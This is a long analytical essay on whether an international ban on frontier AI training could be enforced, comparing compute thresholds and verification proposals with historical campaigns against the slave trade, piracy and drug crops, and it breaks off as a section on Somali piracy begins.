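# How easily frontier AI training can be hidden, compared with slave ships, pirate vessels and drug crops

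## Nadelmann's claim about hidden activities, and how AI training is measured

Frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable AI models of the day, takes place in large buildings full of specialized chips. Several groups have proposed that governments agree to limit or forbid it, because they think further development could end in catastrophe. States have tried to stamp out piracy, the slave trade and the non-medical use of drugs worldwide, with very uneven results. In 1990 the political scientist Ethan Nadelmann argued that the results differed partly because enforcers can get at some activities much more easily than others. His explanation raises the question of how easily a government or company could hide a training run.

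Scholars use the term prohibition regime for the treaties, criminal laws and policing by which most states together ban an activity. Friedrichs notes in *International drug prohibition* that many societies have disapproved of narcotics, but coercion requires a formal regime that specifies which substances and kinds of behavior are banned. Governments wrote those specifications first at the League of Nations and later at the United Nations, whose three drug treaties date from 1961, 1971 and 1988 and have been ratified by nearly every state. The treaties allow medical and scientific use, so police cannot treat all morphine as contraband. An AI ban would face the same difficulty, because the same chips can do both banned and harmless work.

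### What Nadelmann argued

Nadelmann (1990), in *Global prohibition regimes*, tried to explain how norms against particular activities spread until most states make those activities crimes. His cases included piracy, slavery, drug trafficking, counterfeiting, aircraft hijacking and the killing of endangered animals. He gave two main reasons why states form these regimes. First, one country's police, or two countries' police working together, cannot cope with crime that crosses many borders. Second, people campaign against activities for reasons that have little to do with profit or power, such as religious belief, humanitarian feeling, fear, prejudice and the urge to convert others.

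*Nadelman* (2008), a blogger's reading notes on Nadelmann's article, quotes his account of how a regime develops. At first, most societies accept the activity under certain conditions, and states are often its main practitioners. Jurists, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil, and governments gradually withdraw from it. Next, the campaigners press all states for criminal laws and conventions. Where they succeed, police act against the activity in much of the world and international bodies coordinate the work. Some regimes reach a fifth stage, in which the activity persists only on a small scale and in obscure places.

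Frontier training is near the start of this path. Companies do it openly, and campaigners have only begun to press for a ban. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that by late 2025 about 68,000 people had signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports developing it.

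Nadelmann's claim about enforcement concerns how much a ban suppresses an activity in the late stages of a regime. He wrote that success depends on how committed states are to the regime's norms, how many resources they devote to it, and "the vulnerability of the activity to its enforcement measures". In the body of the article he put more weight on vulnerability. He wrote there that reaching the fifth stage has come to depend "primarily" on the nature of the activity and its "susceptibility to criminal justice measures", and that technological change can strongly influence both.

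The two statements differ slightly. They can probably be reconciled if commitment and money get a ban into the laws of most countries, and the nature of the activity then has the most influence on how much of it the police can eliminate. Commitment still matters at that stage. According to the blogger's summary, a state that refuses to conform can badly undermine a regime, and bringing such states into line is one of the great challenges these regimes face.

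Nadelmann's phrase also ties vulnerability to particular measures. A tax inspector or a satellite may easily detect a smuggler whom naval patrols never catch, and the chances of detection change as smugglers and enforcers acquire new tools. Any answer for AI training therefore applies to a particular date and set of detection tools.

Vulnerability is a broader idea than concealability, which is how easily people can carry on an activity without enforcers finding it. *Drug Prohibition in the United States* (Nadelmann, 1991; first published in *Science* in 1989) illustrates the difference by comparing smuggled marijuana with cocaine and heroin. Marijuana takes up far more room per dollar of value, so it is "harder to conceal and easier to detect", and stepped-up interception of shipments seemed to have raised its price to American buyers. Smugglers could hide cocaine and heroin in furniture,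 flowers, cars and their own bodies. Over the same decade, the wholesale price of a kilo of cocaine fell by 80%, while the purity of a gram at retail rose from 12% to about 60%. The comparison is fairly good because the same agencies worked the same borders, although supply and demand for marijuana and cocaine surely changed in other ways.

The success with marijuana then backfired. Growers in the United States took up the crop and became some of the world's leading producers, and many international traffickers appear to have switched to cocaine.

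Hiding is only part of Nadelmann's explanation for why drug control abroad had failed. Growers did hide illicit crops among legal ones and plant in remote areas. But coca could grow on about 2.5 million square miles of South America, and growers were using fewer than 700 of them. Insurgents or trafficking gangs controlled some of the producing regions. Traffickers bribed and intimidated officials, and the trade gave hundreds of thousands of people a living wage. Finding every coca field by satellite would have removed none of these obstacles. Nadelmann was arguing for legalization and so had a reason to emphasize failure, but the price and purity figures came from reports that the US Drug Enforcement Administration edited.

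### Demand, interests and power

*The policy construction of illegal markets*, a synthesis of case studies of different illegal trades, attributes weak control to powerful legal interests that oppose tight regulation. It also argues that in markets with large underlying demand, control rarely reduces the activity by much unless states use draconian methods. Neither explanation depends on how easily the activity can be hidden.

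Most drugs are both easy to hide and in high demand, so it is hard to tell whether drug bans fail because of demand and lobbying or because of concealability. Frontier training also has enormous demand for its products, and the companies that do it are among the richest in the world, but its sites are very large and so harder to hide. If demand and lobbying defeat bans, the size of data centers will not help an AI ban much. If concealability is a large part of the reason bans fail, an AI ban starts with an advantage that drug police never had. The most useful historical cases are those in which demand stayed strong while the ease of hiding changed.

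Drugs alone may also be a misleading guide to prohibition. Caulkins (2025), in *Legalization, Decriminalization, and Other Alternatives to Prohibitions That Create Illegal Markets*, looks at relaxed and reversed prohibitions across many goods and services, and argues that anyone who studies a single domain will easily come to believe myths about prohibition. *From Slaves to Synths?* makes the sweeping claim that prohibition alone seldom halts the spread of a technology and may drive it underground or offshore. The claim about moving offshore seems right for data centers, since an owner can build in a country that has not joined the ban. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay in favor of closing off the most dangerous AI development, concludes that such a ban has to be international, though each country could enforce it at home without a world body. Whether a banned activity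 can go underground depends on its size, and a data center that draws as much power as a town is much harder to hide than a kilo of cocaine under a car seat.

*Governing Guns, Opposing Opium* (Efrat 2008) addresses an earlier question, whether states agree on a regime at all. By Efrat's count, 22 global agreements regulated twelve goods by 2008, including drugs, small arms and antiquities. Trade in these goods benefits some countries and harms others. Exporters and buyers press their governments to leave the trade alone. Governments of countries harmed by the trade want to control it, and so do some governments whose citizens object on principle to harm done abroad. Cooperation fails if the governments that resist control are strong, while strong governments that favor control coerce the rest.

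Efrat's theory implies that a ban on frontier AI training is unlikely while the countries with most of the computing power, above all the United States and China, prefer to keep training. If both came to support a ban, its prospects would be fairly good, because few other countries could hold out against them. The theory does not by itself show whether a ban, once agreed, would suppress training. Agreement does affect enforcement through what Nadelmann called commitment, since a government that signed under pressure has little reason to police its own companies well.

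Jojarth (2009) studied the design of four regimes, those against narcotics, money laundering, conflict diamonds and small arms. Some countries profit from illicit trade, so an agreement needs strong compliance mechanisms to stop them from evading their obligations. It may also need to adjust quickly as the trade changes, and it is hard to be both strict and flexible. This would be an acute problem for an AI agreement, because the parties would need a limit that nobody could argue their way around, and would also need to keep lowering it as training methods improved.

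Nadelmann later gave more weight to power. Andreas and Nadelmann (2006), in *Policing the Globe*, attribute the spread of international policing mainly to Western powers that exported their own definitions of crime, partly for gain and partly out of moral conviction. They also write that "the failure of a global prohibition regime does not necessarily signal its future demise" (quoted by Smith in a *Book Review* for the newsletter Drug War Chronicle), and they expect drug prohibition to last for its symbolic value. A treaty that is still in force after fifty years may therefore have achieved very little, and a better test is how much of the banned activity continued.

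### Four questions to put to any ban

People who design AI treaties tend to look to arms control. The speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on one such proposal, cited the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of these agreements cover things that governments own or license. Slavers, pirates and drug growers signed no treaties and had strong reasons to hide, and governments sometimes helped them do it. An AI ban would have to deal with both states that cheat and firms that evade enforcement, so the criminal precedents are useful alongside the military ones.

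Nadelmann's word "vulnerability" covers several jobs that enforcers have to manage one after another. Taking them apart gives four questions, which apply to a ship or a field as well as to a data center:

- Can enforcers find the object? This is concealability in the narrow sense, and it depends on bulk, location and the instruments of the day.
- Can they tell that its use is the banned one? A merchant ship can carry captives or cloth, and a hall full of chips can train a forbidden model or run a bank's software.
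- Can they act against it? Someone needs both the legal right and the physical means, and must be willing to use them.
- Can they stop people replacing it or moving it? If a seized cargo or a closed site reappears elsewhere within months, enforcers have only raised the cost of doing business.

The American marijuana trade shows why a good answer to one question is not enough. Customs officers got better at finding the bales, could easily tell what was in them, and could seize them on the spot. The price seems to have risen, but the trade recovered because domestic growers could replace the lost supply. The rival accounts also fit within these questions. Demand mainly affects replacement, since high prices pay for new supply, and political interests mainly affect whether anybody acts.

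### What training needs, and the units

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set through training. They start with arbitrary values, run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this until the model predicts well. This long first phase is called pre-training. Then, in post-training, developers use examples, feedback and practice problems to make the model useful and improve particular skills. Running the finished model to answer people's requests is called inference. Pre-training, post-training and inference all consist of arithmetic on an enormous scale, and the same chips can do all three.

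Those chips are AI accelerators, processors that do very many multiplications at once and have fast memory beside them. In the generation of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, a typical server holds eight. Technicians stack the servers in racks and connect them with fast cables and switches, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results. For the same reason, developers have usually kept all the chips for a run in one place. Decentralized training is an attempt to avoid the need for a single site by spreading a run over many smaller ones.

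The rest of the building serves the chips. Transformers and backup supplies feed them electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and chillers or cooling towers carry the heat away. The halls that hold the chips can be small. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), an analysis of how governments might enforce AI agreements, cites an estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in roughly 2,000 square meters. A hundred fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

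Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication. They measure a machine's speed in FLOP per second. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10^15 (a million billion) FLOP per second at a precision common in training. Because chips vary so much, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power.

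The third unit is the megawatt, a measure of power. Koopmanschap and Barten put a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. That is low for H100s themselves, since a server with eight of them can draw a little over 10 kilowatts, excluding cooling. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so they need less power per H100-equivalent. The ratio is good enough for rough estimates.

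By these figures, a 10-megawatt site with 10,000 H100s does 10^19 FLOP per second at full theoretical speed. It would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours, one of 10^25 in about 12 days, and one of 10^27 in a little over three years. Real runs reach perhaps a third to a half of the theoretical speed, so they take two to three times as long.

### Where the proposed bans draw the line

Most proposals for an AI ban rest on a compute threshold, an amount of computing, measured in FLOP, above which the agreement forbids or monitors the work. Aguirre wants prohibited development to be defined as crisply as possible, with verification and enforcement that work in practice. A compute threshold helps because an inspector can at least count chips and hours, while nobody can yet measure from outside a building how dangerous the model inside will be. But FLOP is only a proxy for that danger.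 Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lets developers train more capable models under any fixed threshold every year.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four set thresholds, while the others focus on verification methods and do not specify a number. The four are the draft treaty in Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*; Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*; Miotti and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path*; and Aguirre's essay. The H100 conversions below use a round figure of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

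| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | License or monitoring for runs above | Ban on clusters faster than | License or monitoring for clusters from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
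| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor work above their lower threshold, whereas Miotti and colleagues, like Aguirre, would require a license. Scher and colleagues would also separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, a developer could take a model that is already legal and keep improving it.

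The strictest proposed ban sets its training limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The limits proposed by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues would make it illegal to train such a model again. Aguirre would allow it with a license, as would Miotti and colleagues. A low limit leaves a margin against algorithmic progress, but it also brings many more possible violators, and much smaller buildings, within the scope of the ban.

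The 16-H100 threshold is only two servers' worth of chips, but at full speed they would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, the point where Scher and colleagues want monitoring to begin. They would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. Among the looser proposals, a cluster at the speed limit set by Miotti and colleagues would take more than three years to perform 10^27 FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would stop a developer well before the cap on total FLOP did. Under Aguirre's figures, a cluster at the speed limit could reach 10^27 FLOP in under four months.

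A numerical limit has to be enforced. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes how this could be done, using the agreement of Scher and colleagues as its model. States would gather all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers and track chip production closely so that new chips went only to those centers. They would also restrict research that could undermine the arrangement, including work on distributed training and on more capable general-purpose AI. People could keep using existing models. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor inference and bring even small clusters capable of running the model under monitoring.

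Most of this corresponds to the four questions. Gathering the chips into known buildings makes them easier to find, and monitoring inside those buildings lets inspectors tell forbidden training from permitted use. Chip tracking guards against replacement, as do the research restrictions in the draft by Scher and colleagues, which cover both consumer hardware that could train AI efficiently and new ways of making untracked chips. They argue that monitoring is feasible largely because making advanced chips is currently so complex and centralized. Their draft also holds each state responsible for its own part of a forbidden project, so that developers cannot escape the ban by dividing the work between countries.

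Koopmanschap and Barten similarly split verification into keeping monitored chips from banned work, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden capacity. They expect the last to become unworkable first as thresholds fall. They don't analyse what governments do after detection or what would make the response a deterrent. They also leave out legal and sovereignty disputes, which they concede may get in the way before any technical limit does. Navies patrolling against the slave trade ran into such legal obstacles early on, when a captain could find a slave ship but have no legal right to seize it.

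## Slave ships and pirate vessels

Britain outlawed the slave trade for its own subjects in 1807, and the next year the Royal Navy sent a few cruisers to the coast of West Africa. The patrols grew into the West Africa Squadron, which hunted slave ships for about sixty years. Sullivan, in *Britain’s War Against the Slave Trade*, estimates that it captured roughly 1,600 ships and freed roughly 150,000 people. The campaign cost almost £40 million, and around 2,000 seamen died in it.

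According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarizes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, more than 14% of the fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak, around 1850. Even so, the patrols reduced the trade modestly at best.

Most slave ships got through even though they were hard to hide. A ship spent weeks crossing the Atlantic with several hundred people below deck, and an officer who opened a hatch knew at once what it was carrying. But the officers who found these ships often had no right to seize them, and traders could replace the ships they lost for as long as planters in Brazil and Cuba kept buying enslaved people.

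### How many ships got through

Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014), in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, count about 9,000 voyages after 1807 that carried, or tried to carry, captives from Africa to the Americas. Warships of all nations detained ships on fewer than a quarter of these voyages. Slavers landed 2.8 million people in the same period, overwhelmingly in Brazil and Cuba. Another 180,969 people, about 6% of those whom traders carried off, came off captured or wrecked ships or out of pens on the coast, and officials registered most of them as free.

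That percentage somewhat understates the navies' success, because much of the trade was still lawful. The traffic to Cuba was legal under Spanish law until 1820, and the traffic to Brazil was legal until 1830. Domingues da Silva and colleagues estimate that leaving out the lawful trade would double the percentage, which makes it roughly one captive in eight. The navies did better at catching ships than at freeing people because only one intercepted ship in three had captives aboard.

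How free the rescued Africans were also depended on where they were landed. Most of the people the navy landed at Sierra Leone, a British colony, settled there or went home. In Cuba and Brazil the authorities hired out freed Africans as apprentices for repeated terms, and Lord Palmerston, for many years Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that they were "virtually slaves".

Barcia Zequeira (2022), in *Caracterizando la trata ilegal en Cuba*, puts the number of Africans illegally landed in Cuba between 1821 and 1866 at more than 500,000. RioOnWatch, a news site, used the SlaveVoyages database to report that traders illegally landed about 564,000 people around Rio de Janeiro between 1835 and 1850. Together that is more than a million people, without counting the other Brazilian ports.

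The estimates in SlaveVoyages' *Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, which historians built from records of individual voyages, show who carried the captives. The figures are for people put aboard in Africa.

| Period | All carriers | Britain | United States | Portugal and Brazil | Spain and Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1776–1800 | 2,008,670 | 748,612 | 67,443 | 673,167 | 6,415 |
| 1801–1825 | 1,876,992 | 283,959 | 109,545 | 1,160,601 | 168,087 |
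| 1826–1850 | 1,770,978 | 0 | 1,850 | 1,299,969 | 400,728 |
| 1851–1866 | 225,609 | 0 | 476 | 9,309 | 215,824 |

Britain's slave trade disappeared, and the American one nearly did. British and American merchants needed ports, insurers and courts at home, and their governments controlled all of these. But the total transatlantic slave trade was only 12% smaller in 1826–1850 than in 1776–1800, because Portuguese, Brazilian and Spanish traders took over most of the business. After 1850 the total fell by 87%.

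### The right of search

In peacetime a warship generally had no right to stop another country's merchant ships. The Royal Navy had seized foreign slavers during the wars against Napoleon, over their governments' protests, but after 1815 Britain needed those governments' consent, and it paid some of them for it. Britain promised Portugal £300,000 and forgave the rest of a £600,000 loan, and it paid Spain £400,000 (Martinez 2008, *Antislavery Courts*). In 1817 Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands signed treaties with Britain that let each side's navy search the other's merchant ships for captives.

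Captured ships went before mixed courts, which had one judge from each country. If the judges disagreed, the court drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one of the two countries. By Martinez's figures, these courts condemned 567 ships and released 56. The Sierra Leone courts handled the great majority of the cases.

The hard part was bringing a ship within the terms of a treaty. Portugal had given up the slave trade only north of the equator, and most of its captives were shipped to Brazil from ports farther south. In the 1830s a British cruiser captured the *Maria da Gloria* with more than four hundred people aboard. Nobody doubted that it was a slave ship, but the court at Rio refused the case because the ship was Portuguese and not Brazilian. A prize crew sailed it back across the Atlantic to Sierra Leone, where the judges ruled that they had to return it to its owner because the cruiser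 had captured it south of the equator. They wrote to London that they were distressed to watch it leave with its captives for a third crossing.

Slavers also lied about their nationality. A ship might carry French and Portuguese flags with matching papers, and fly the Portuguese flag for French warships and the French flag for British ones. Portugal's consul in Havana supplied papers to slavers until Lisbon revoked the consul's authority. The courts learned to look beyond the documents to where the owner lived and did business, and what route the ship had been following. In one such case, recorded in the *Mixed Court report on seized 'Eliza Davidson'*, the judges did not believe that a brig would return to its American owners. They decided that its charter was really a sale to a Spaniard, and condemned the ship as Spanish.

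France and the United States, whose navies and merchant fleets were among the largest in the world, stayed out of the system. France was the smaller problem. In 1831 it agreed to mutual searches as long as each country tried its own ships, and the French flag soon became rare in the trade. It stayed rare after 1845, when French politicians forced an end to the searches and France promised to station its own warships off the African coast.

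The American dispute lasted much longer. The United States had made slave trading a form of piracy, punishable by death, in 1820. But President James Monroe thought mixed courts were incompatible with the Constitution, and he called peacetime searches for any offense short of piracy "repugnant to the feelings of the nation". A treaty of 1824 would have got around this by having both countries treat slavers as pirates, whom any navy could stop. It failed when the Senate added conditions that Britain rejected. In 1840 the British and American commanders off West Africa agreed on their own to hand over each other's slavers, but Washington disavowed the agreement the following year.

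London then ordered its captains to leave American ships alone, even those with captives aboard. They could still check the papers of a ship whose American flag looked false. An 1842 treaty committed the United States to keeping a squadron off Africa but gave Britain no right of search. The US Navy brought 103 slave ships to trial between 1837 and 1862, though few of the crew members charged were convicted and only one was executed. Martinez also writes that, for many years, American law did not cover ships that were fitted out for slaving but still empty. A slaver could therefore sail to Africa under the American flag, safe from the British, and change flags after taking captives aboard.

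It is hard to say how much the American refusal mattered. Palmerston told Parliament that it could not by itself defeat the naval police if every other country joined. Martinez finds that claims about heavy use of the French and American flags were somewhat exaggerated, and that slavers under pressure mostly came to prefer flying no flag. Anyone could board such a ship, but its crew was less exposed to punishment under the laws of a home country. In the 1850s, however, ships under the American flag or no flag dominated the trade to Cuba. In the table above, American carriers account for only 476 captives in those years, probably because the estimates classify a voyage by who was behind it and not by the flag it flew. Both sets of evidence fit Spanish traders using American cover.

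### The equipment clause

The treaties of 1817 let a naval captain seize a ship only if he found captives aboard. An empty slaver could therefore wait off the African coast with its decks and chains ready, in full view of a cruiser, without being seized. Traders kept captives in pens on shore, called barracoons, so that they could load the ship quickly. The navy then had to catch it at sea as it left.

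Britain worked to close this gap in stages. Amendments with Spain in 1822 and Portugal in 1823 let the courts condemn a ship if captives had been aboard earlier in the same voyage. Judges considered papers, witnesses, objects left in the hold, and the smell that lingered after a ship had carried hundreds of people. The amendments did not cover ships that had not yet taken captives aboard.

The equipment clause dealt with those. It was a treaty term that let navies seize a ship fitted out for slaving even with no captives aboard. Article IX of the Anglo-Portuguese treaty of 1842, which The Gazette, the British government's official journal, printed, allowed a captain to detain a ship and send it for trial if "any of the things hereinafter mentioned" turned up in its outfit. The list included:

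- hatches with open gratings, where merchant ships usually had closed ones;
- more partitions in the hold or on deck than lawful trade required;
- spare planks that the crew could lay down as a second deck, for captives;
- shackles, bolts or handcuffs;
- more water than the crew would drink;
- an extraordinary number of water casks;
- more mess tubs, which held food, than the crew would use.

Under the schedule in the Irish Statute Book's *Slave Trade Act, 1873*, any one of these fittings, such as shackles, was prima facie evidence of slaving, which settled the matter unless the ship's owner could show an innocent purpose. The fitting did not have to be aboard at the time of the search, as long as there was proof that it had been aboard during the voyage. The navy therefore no longer had to produce captives to make its case.

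The entry for casks, which The Gazette gives in full, shows how the drafters handled equipment that also had a lawful use. Merchants bought palm oil on the same coast and needed casks to carry it. A master could keep extra casks if he had a certificate from the customs house at his port of departure, stating that the owners had given a financial guarantee to use them only for palm oil or other lawful goods. Most of the other items were easier to judge, since an honest merchant had no need of a slave deck. Inspectors could not identify banned AI work from the chips in the same way, since permitted work runs on the same ones.

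The countries that mattered adopted the clause slowly:

- The Netherlands accepted it readily, but slavers seldom used the Dutch flag after 1817.
- Spain resisted for years, agreed in principle in September 1834 and signed in June 1835. By January 1836 the news had still not reached Spanish officials in Havana.
- Brazil's legislature never ratified it. In 1839 British judges at Rio and Sierra Leone began to read it into the existing treaty, usually over the objections of their Brazilian colleagues. Martinez thinks that the Brazilians probably had the better legal argument.
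- Portugal held out until July 1842.
- The United States accepted it in 1862, in the treaty that finally granted Britain the right of search.

After Spain signed, slaving under the Spanish flag fell noticeably, and slaving under the Portuguese flag rose sharply. Martinez calls this a correlation and doesn't claim to have proved the cause, since the whole trade was growing. But Spanish owners had an obvious reason to buy Portuguese papers, and the courts found many ships with those papers to be Spanish and condemned them. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to seize Portuguese slavers without Portugal's consent and take them to British courts. Palmerston wrote privately that if Portugal declared war, so much the better, since several of its colonies would suit Britain very well. Portugal gave in and signed the 1842 treaty, and slaving under its flag then declined.

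The clause clearly led to more seizures. The mixed courts condemned at least 225 ships that had no captives aboard. At an average of about 400 captives per voyage, those ships could have carried some 90,000 people. Martinez warns that many of them may have been carried on other ships, since the traders still held them in the barracoons and still had customers. Commander Henry Matson, who served off West Africa for almost all of that time, told Parliament that the trade there had dropped a great deal after 1835. Other traders probably moved south of the equator, where the navy was weaker until the end of the decade.

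Slavers had other easy ways to replace lost ships and crews. The courts auctioned condemned ships, and slavers could buy them back until officials began breaking some of them up. For years the courts had no power to hold the crews. In 1841 the British commissioners at Sierra Leone complained that released sailors were manning slave ships that would otherwise have been short of hands.

### How the trade ended

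Between 1830 and 1845, about 19% of known slaving voyages came before a mixed court, and the share reached 39% for voyages that began in 1835. These figures are probably too high, because the list of known voyages draws partly on court records. Traders could treat a one-in-five risk as a business cost, since they could cover the loss of one ship in five, with everything aboard, by charging about 25% more. Prices did rise, and insurers charged more or at times refused cover, but planters went on buying because sugar and coffee were still profitable. William Smith, a former judge at Sierra Leone, told Parliament that suppression had failed "because the demand for slaves will always create a supply".

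Smith was right about the patrols but wrong about demand, as events in Brazil soon showed. Brazil had agreed by treaty to end the trade in 1830, and passed a law against it in 1831. The law seemed to work at first. RioOnWatch's *Research Indicates that Rio Received Two Million Enslaved Africans* reports that arrivals at Rio fell from 31,000 in 1830 to 900 in 1831. But officials did not enforce the law, and the trade soon recovered. Brazilians still use the phrase "for the English to see" for rules that exist only for show.

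In 1845 the Anglo-Brazilian search treaty lapsed, and Parliament authorized British courts to try Brazilian slavers as pirates. The navy captured many more slavers, but the trade to Brazil still grew in the late 1840s, partly because Britain had removed its tariffs on Brazilian sugar.

British ships then began to attack slavers inside Brazil's territorial waters and even its harbors. One British ship exchanged fire with a Brazilian fort. Brazil was in no position to fight a war, and public feeling against the trade had been growing for some years. In September 1850 the government passed a new law and this time enforced it on shore, policing both the landings and the sales. Arrivals of captives fell from more than 30,000 in 1850 to 5,000 in 1851, and in 1853 there were none. One of the last ships to try was the *Mary E. Smith*, an American schooner that sailed in 1855. Its crew could find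 nowhere to land 400 captives and had begun to run out of food and water when a Brazilian warship caught it.

The British navy helped bring this about, mainly by putting pressure on a government that had always been able to stop the trade, and less by catching ships at sea. The landings had never been well hidden. Slavers who reached Cuban or Brazilian waters took only token precautions, and in 1836 a Havana newspaper carried an advertisement for newly arrived Africans. Officials in both places could have found the traders and buyers with very little effort.

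Cuba's slave trade declined and recovered before it ended. In the early 1840s, a new governor began to enforce the law and shut Havana's open slave markets. Spain passed a stricter law in 1845, and imports reached a record low around 1851. Sugar prices then rose, the authorities relaxed enforcement, and the trade revived. Britain did not repeat the tactics it had used against Brazil's trade, because it feared a clash with the United States and did not want to give the Americans an excuse to annex Cuba.

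The American Civil War changed this. The Lincoln administration wanted to keep Britain from siding with the Confederacy, and it also opposed the slave trade on principle. The *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* of April 1862 allowed mutual searches and set up mixed courts, which never heard a case because slavers stopped using the American flag. The trade had ended by 1867.

Martinez argues that American participation was probably sufficient to end the Cuban trade. That seems too strong, because when the treaty took away the slavers' last safe flag, sugar prices were already falling, Cuban officials were enforcing the law more seriously, and people expected slavery itself to end before long. It is difficult to separate the treaty's effect from the effects of these other changes. The evidence that enforcement on shore mattered is much clearer in Brazil, where slave imports collapsed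 within three years while the United States still refused to let its ships be searched.

Patrols also did better when they targeted the places where slavers loaded. More than four in five captives from the Bight of Benin, on the coast of present-day Benin and Nigeria, left through just two ports. In 1840 Captain Joseph Denman landed at Gallinas, near Sierra Leone, made a treaty with the local chief and, with the chief's men, burned the Spanish traders' storehouses. Slaving in the area dropped sharply. Then a new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, circulated legal advice that such raids were unlawful, and the traders came back. One of them sued Denman for £180,000, and the case was not decided in Denman's favour until 1848. Shutting down a fixed site is easier than stopping a fleet of ships, but only if the navy's government is prepared to defend the raid.

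Enforcers could find slave ships fairly often, and the equipment clause let them recognize even empty ones. But for decades they lacked the legal authority to act, and they could not stop traders from replacing the ships they lost until the buying countries closed their markets. Being able to find the ships helped, but much less than one would expect.

### Forced labor on land

Forced labor continued after the Atlantic slave trade ended. The International Labour Organization and its partners estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021, about 2.7 million more than in 2016. Private employers and criminals exploited most of them, and governments imposed the work on about 3.9 million. The Atlantic slave trade carried about 12.5 million people from Africa over three and a half centuries. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the modern estimate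 counts everyone in forced labor at one time, uses a broader definition than chattel slavery and covers a far larger world population.

Almost every state now bans forced labor, but inspectors still have trouble recognizing it. A garment factory or fishing boat has no slave deck to look for, and it looks much the same whether or not the workers are free to leave. Employers hold people through debts, confiscated passports and threats, and victims may be afraid to talk. Modern law lets a warship board a foreign ship that it reasonably suspects of slave trading, a right that Monroe refused, but this does little good when victims travel on ordinary buses and planes with valid tickets.

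Nineteenth-century officials had the same problem once captives came ashore, because new arrivals disappeared among people planters could still legally own. David Turnbull, a British consul in Havana, wanted the mixed courts to free any slave on a plantation unless the owner could prove lawful import. Like the equipment clause at sea, this would have made the suspect explain the evidence. Spain and Brazil were never likely to accept it. Forced labor is therefore decent evidence for Nadelmann's claim that bans work less well against activities that police cannot easily reach. The evidence is not conclusive, because many governments also make little effort to inspect workplaces and some use forced labor themselves.

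### Pirates in the 1710s and 1720s

Pirate ships are harder to recognize at a distance than slave ships, because nothing about them has to be unusual. In the early eighteenth century, English-speaking pirates in the Atlantic sailed captured merchant ships and flew ordinary flags until they were close to a victim. By the time they could be recognized, it was usually too late to help the victim.

They became numerous after 1713, when the War of the Spanish Succession ended and navies and privateers discharged thousands of sailors. The historian Marcus Rediker estimates that roughly 2,000 were active around 1720, and that by 1726 fewer than 200 remained. British officials used several measures in those years:

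- **Pardons.** In September 1717 George I offered to forgive pirates who surrendered within a year. Hundreds accepted, and though some soon went back to piracy, others helped to hunt their old companions.
- **Ports.** Nassau, in the Bahamas, had been the pirates' main base. Woodes Rogers arrived there as governor in July 1718 with warships and soldiers, and restored royal control.
- **Patrols and trials.** A naval party killed Blackbeard off North Carolina in November 1718. In February 1722 HMS *Swallow* killed Bartholomew Roberts, the most successful pirate of the time, off West Africa, and a court on that coast hanged 52 of the crew. Earlier legislation had already let courts in the colonies try pirates without shipping them to England.
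- **Buyers.** Parliament made trading with pirates a serious crime in 1721. Colonial merchants had bought stolen goods cheaply in earlier decades, but they had less reason to as pirates increasingly robbed the colonies' own trade.

These measures all came within a few years, so no one can say exactly how much each contributed. The loss of ports and buyers probably mattered most. A few warships could not watch the Caribbean, the American coast and West Africa at once, but pirates had to land to repair their hulls, sell their cargo and find recruits, in places where a governor or a merchant might turn them in. Pardons dealt directly with the replacement of lost pirates by letting sailors leave piracy without being hanged.

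The pirates also lacked the legal protection that slavers later had. Any country's navy could attack them, and after Nassau fell no sizable government had an interest in keeping them in business. Spain, Portugal and Brazil supported, or at least tolerated, the slave traders. The hard part of suppressing pirates was finding and recognizing them, but legal authority and markets made up for that.

### Somali pirates

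Somalia had no effective central government after 1991, and by 2008 gangs on its coast were regularly seizing merchant ships and holding the crews for ransom. They used skiffs (small open motorboats) and sometimes launched them from a captured fishing vessel to reach ships hundreds of miles offshore.

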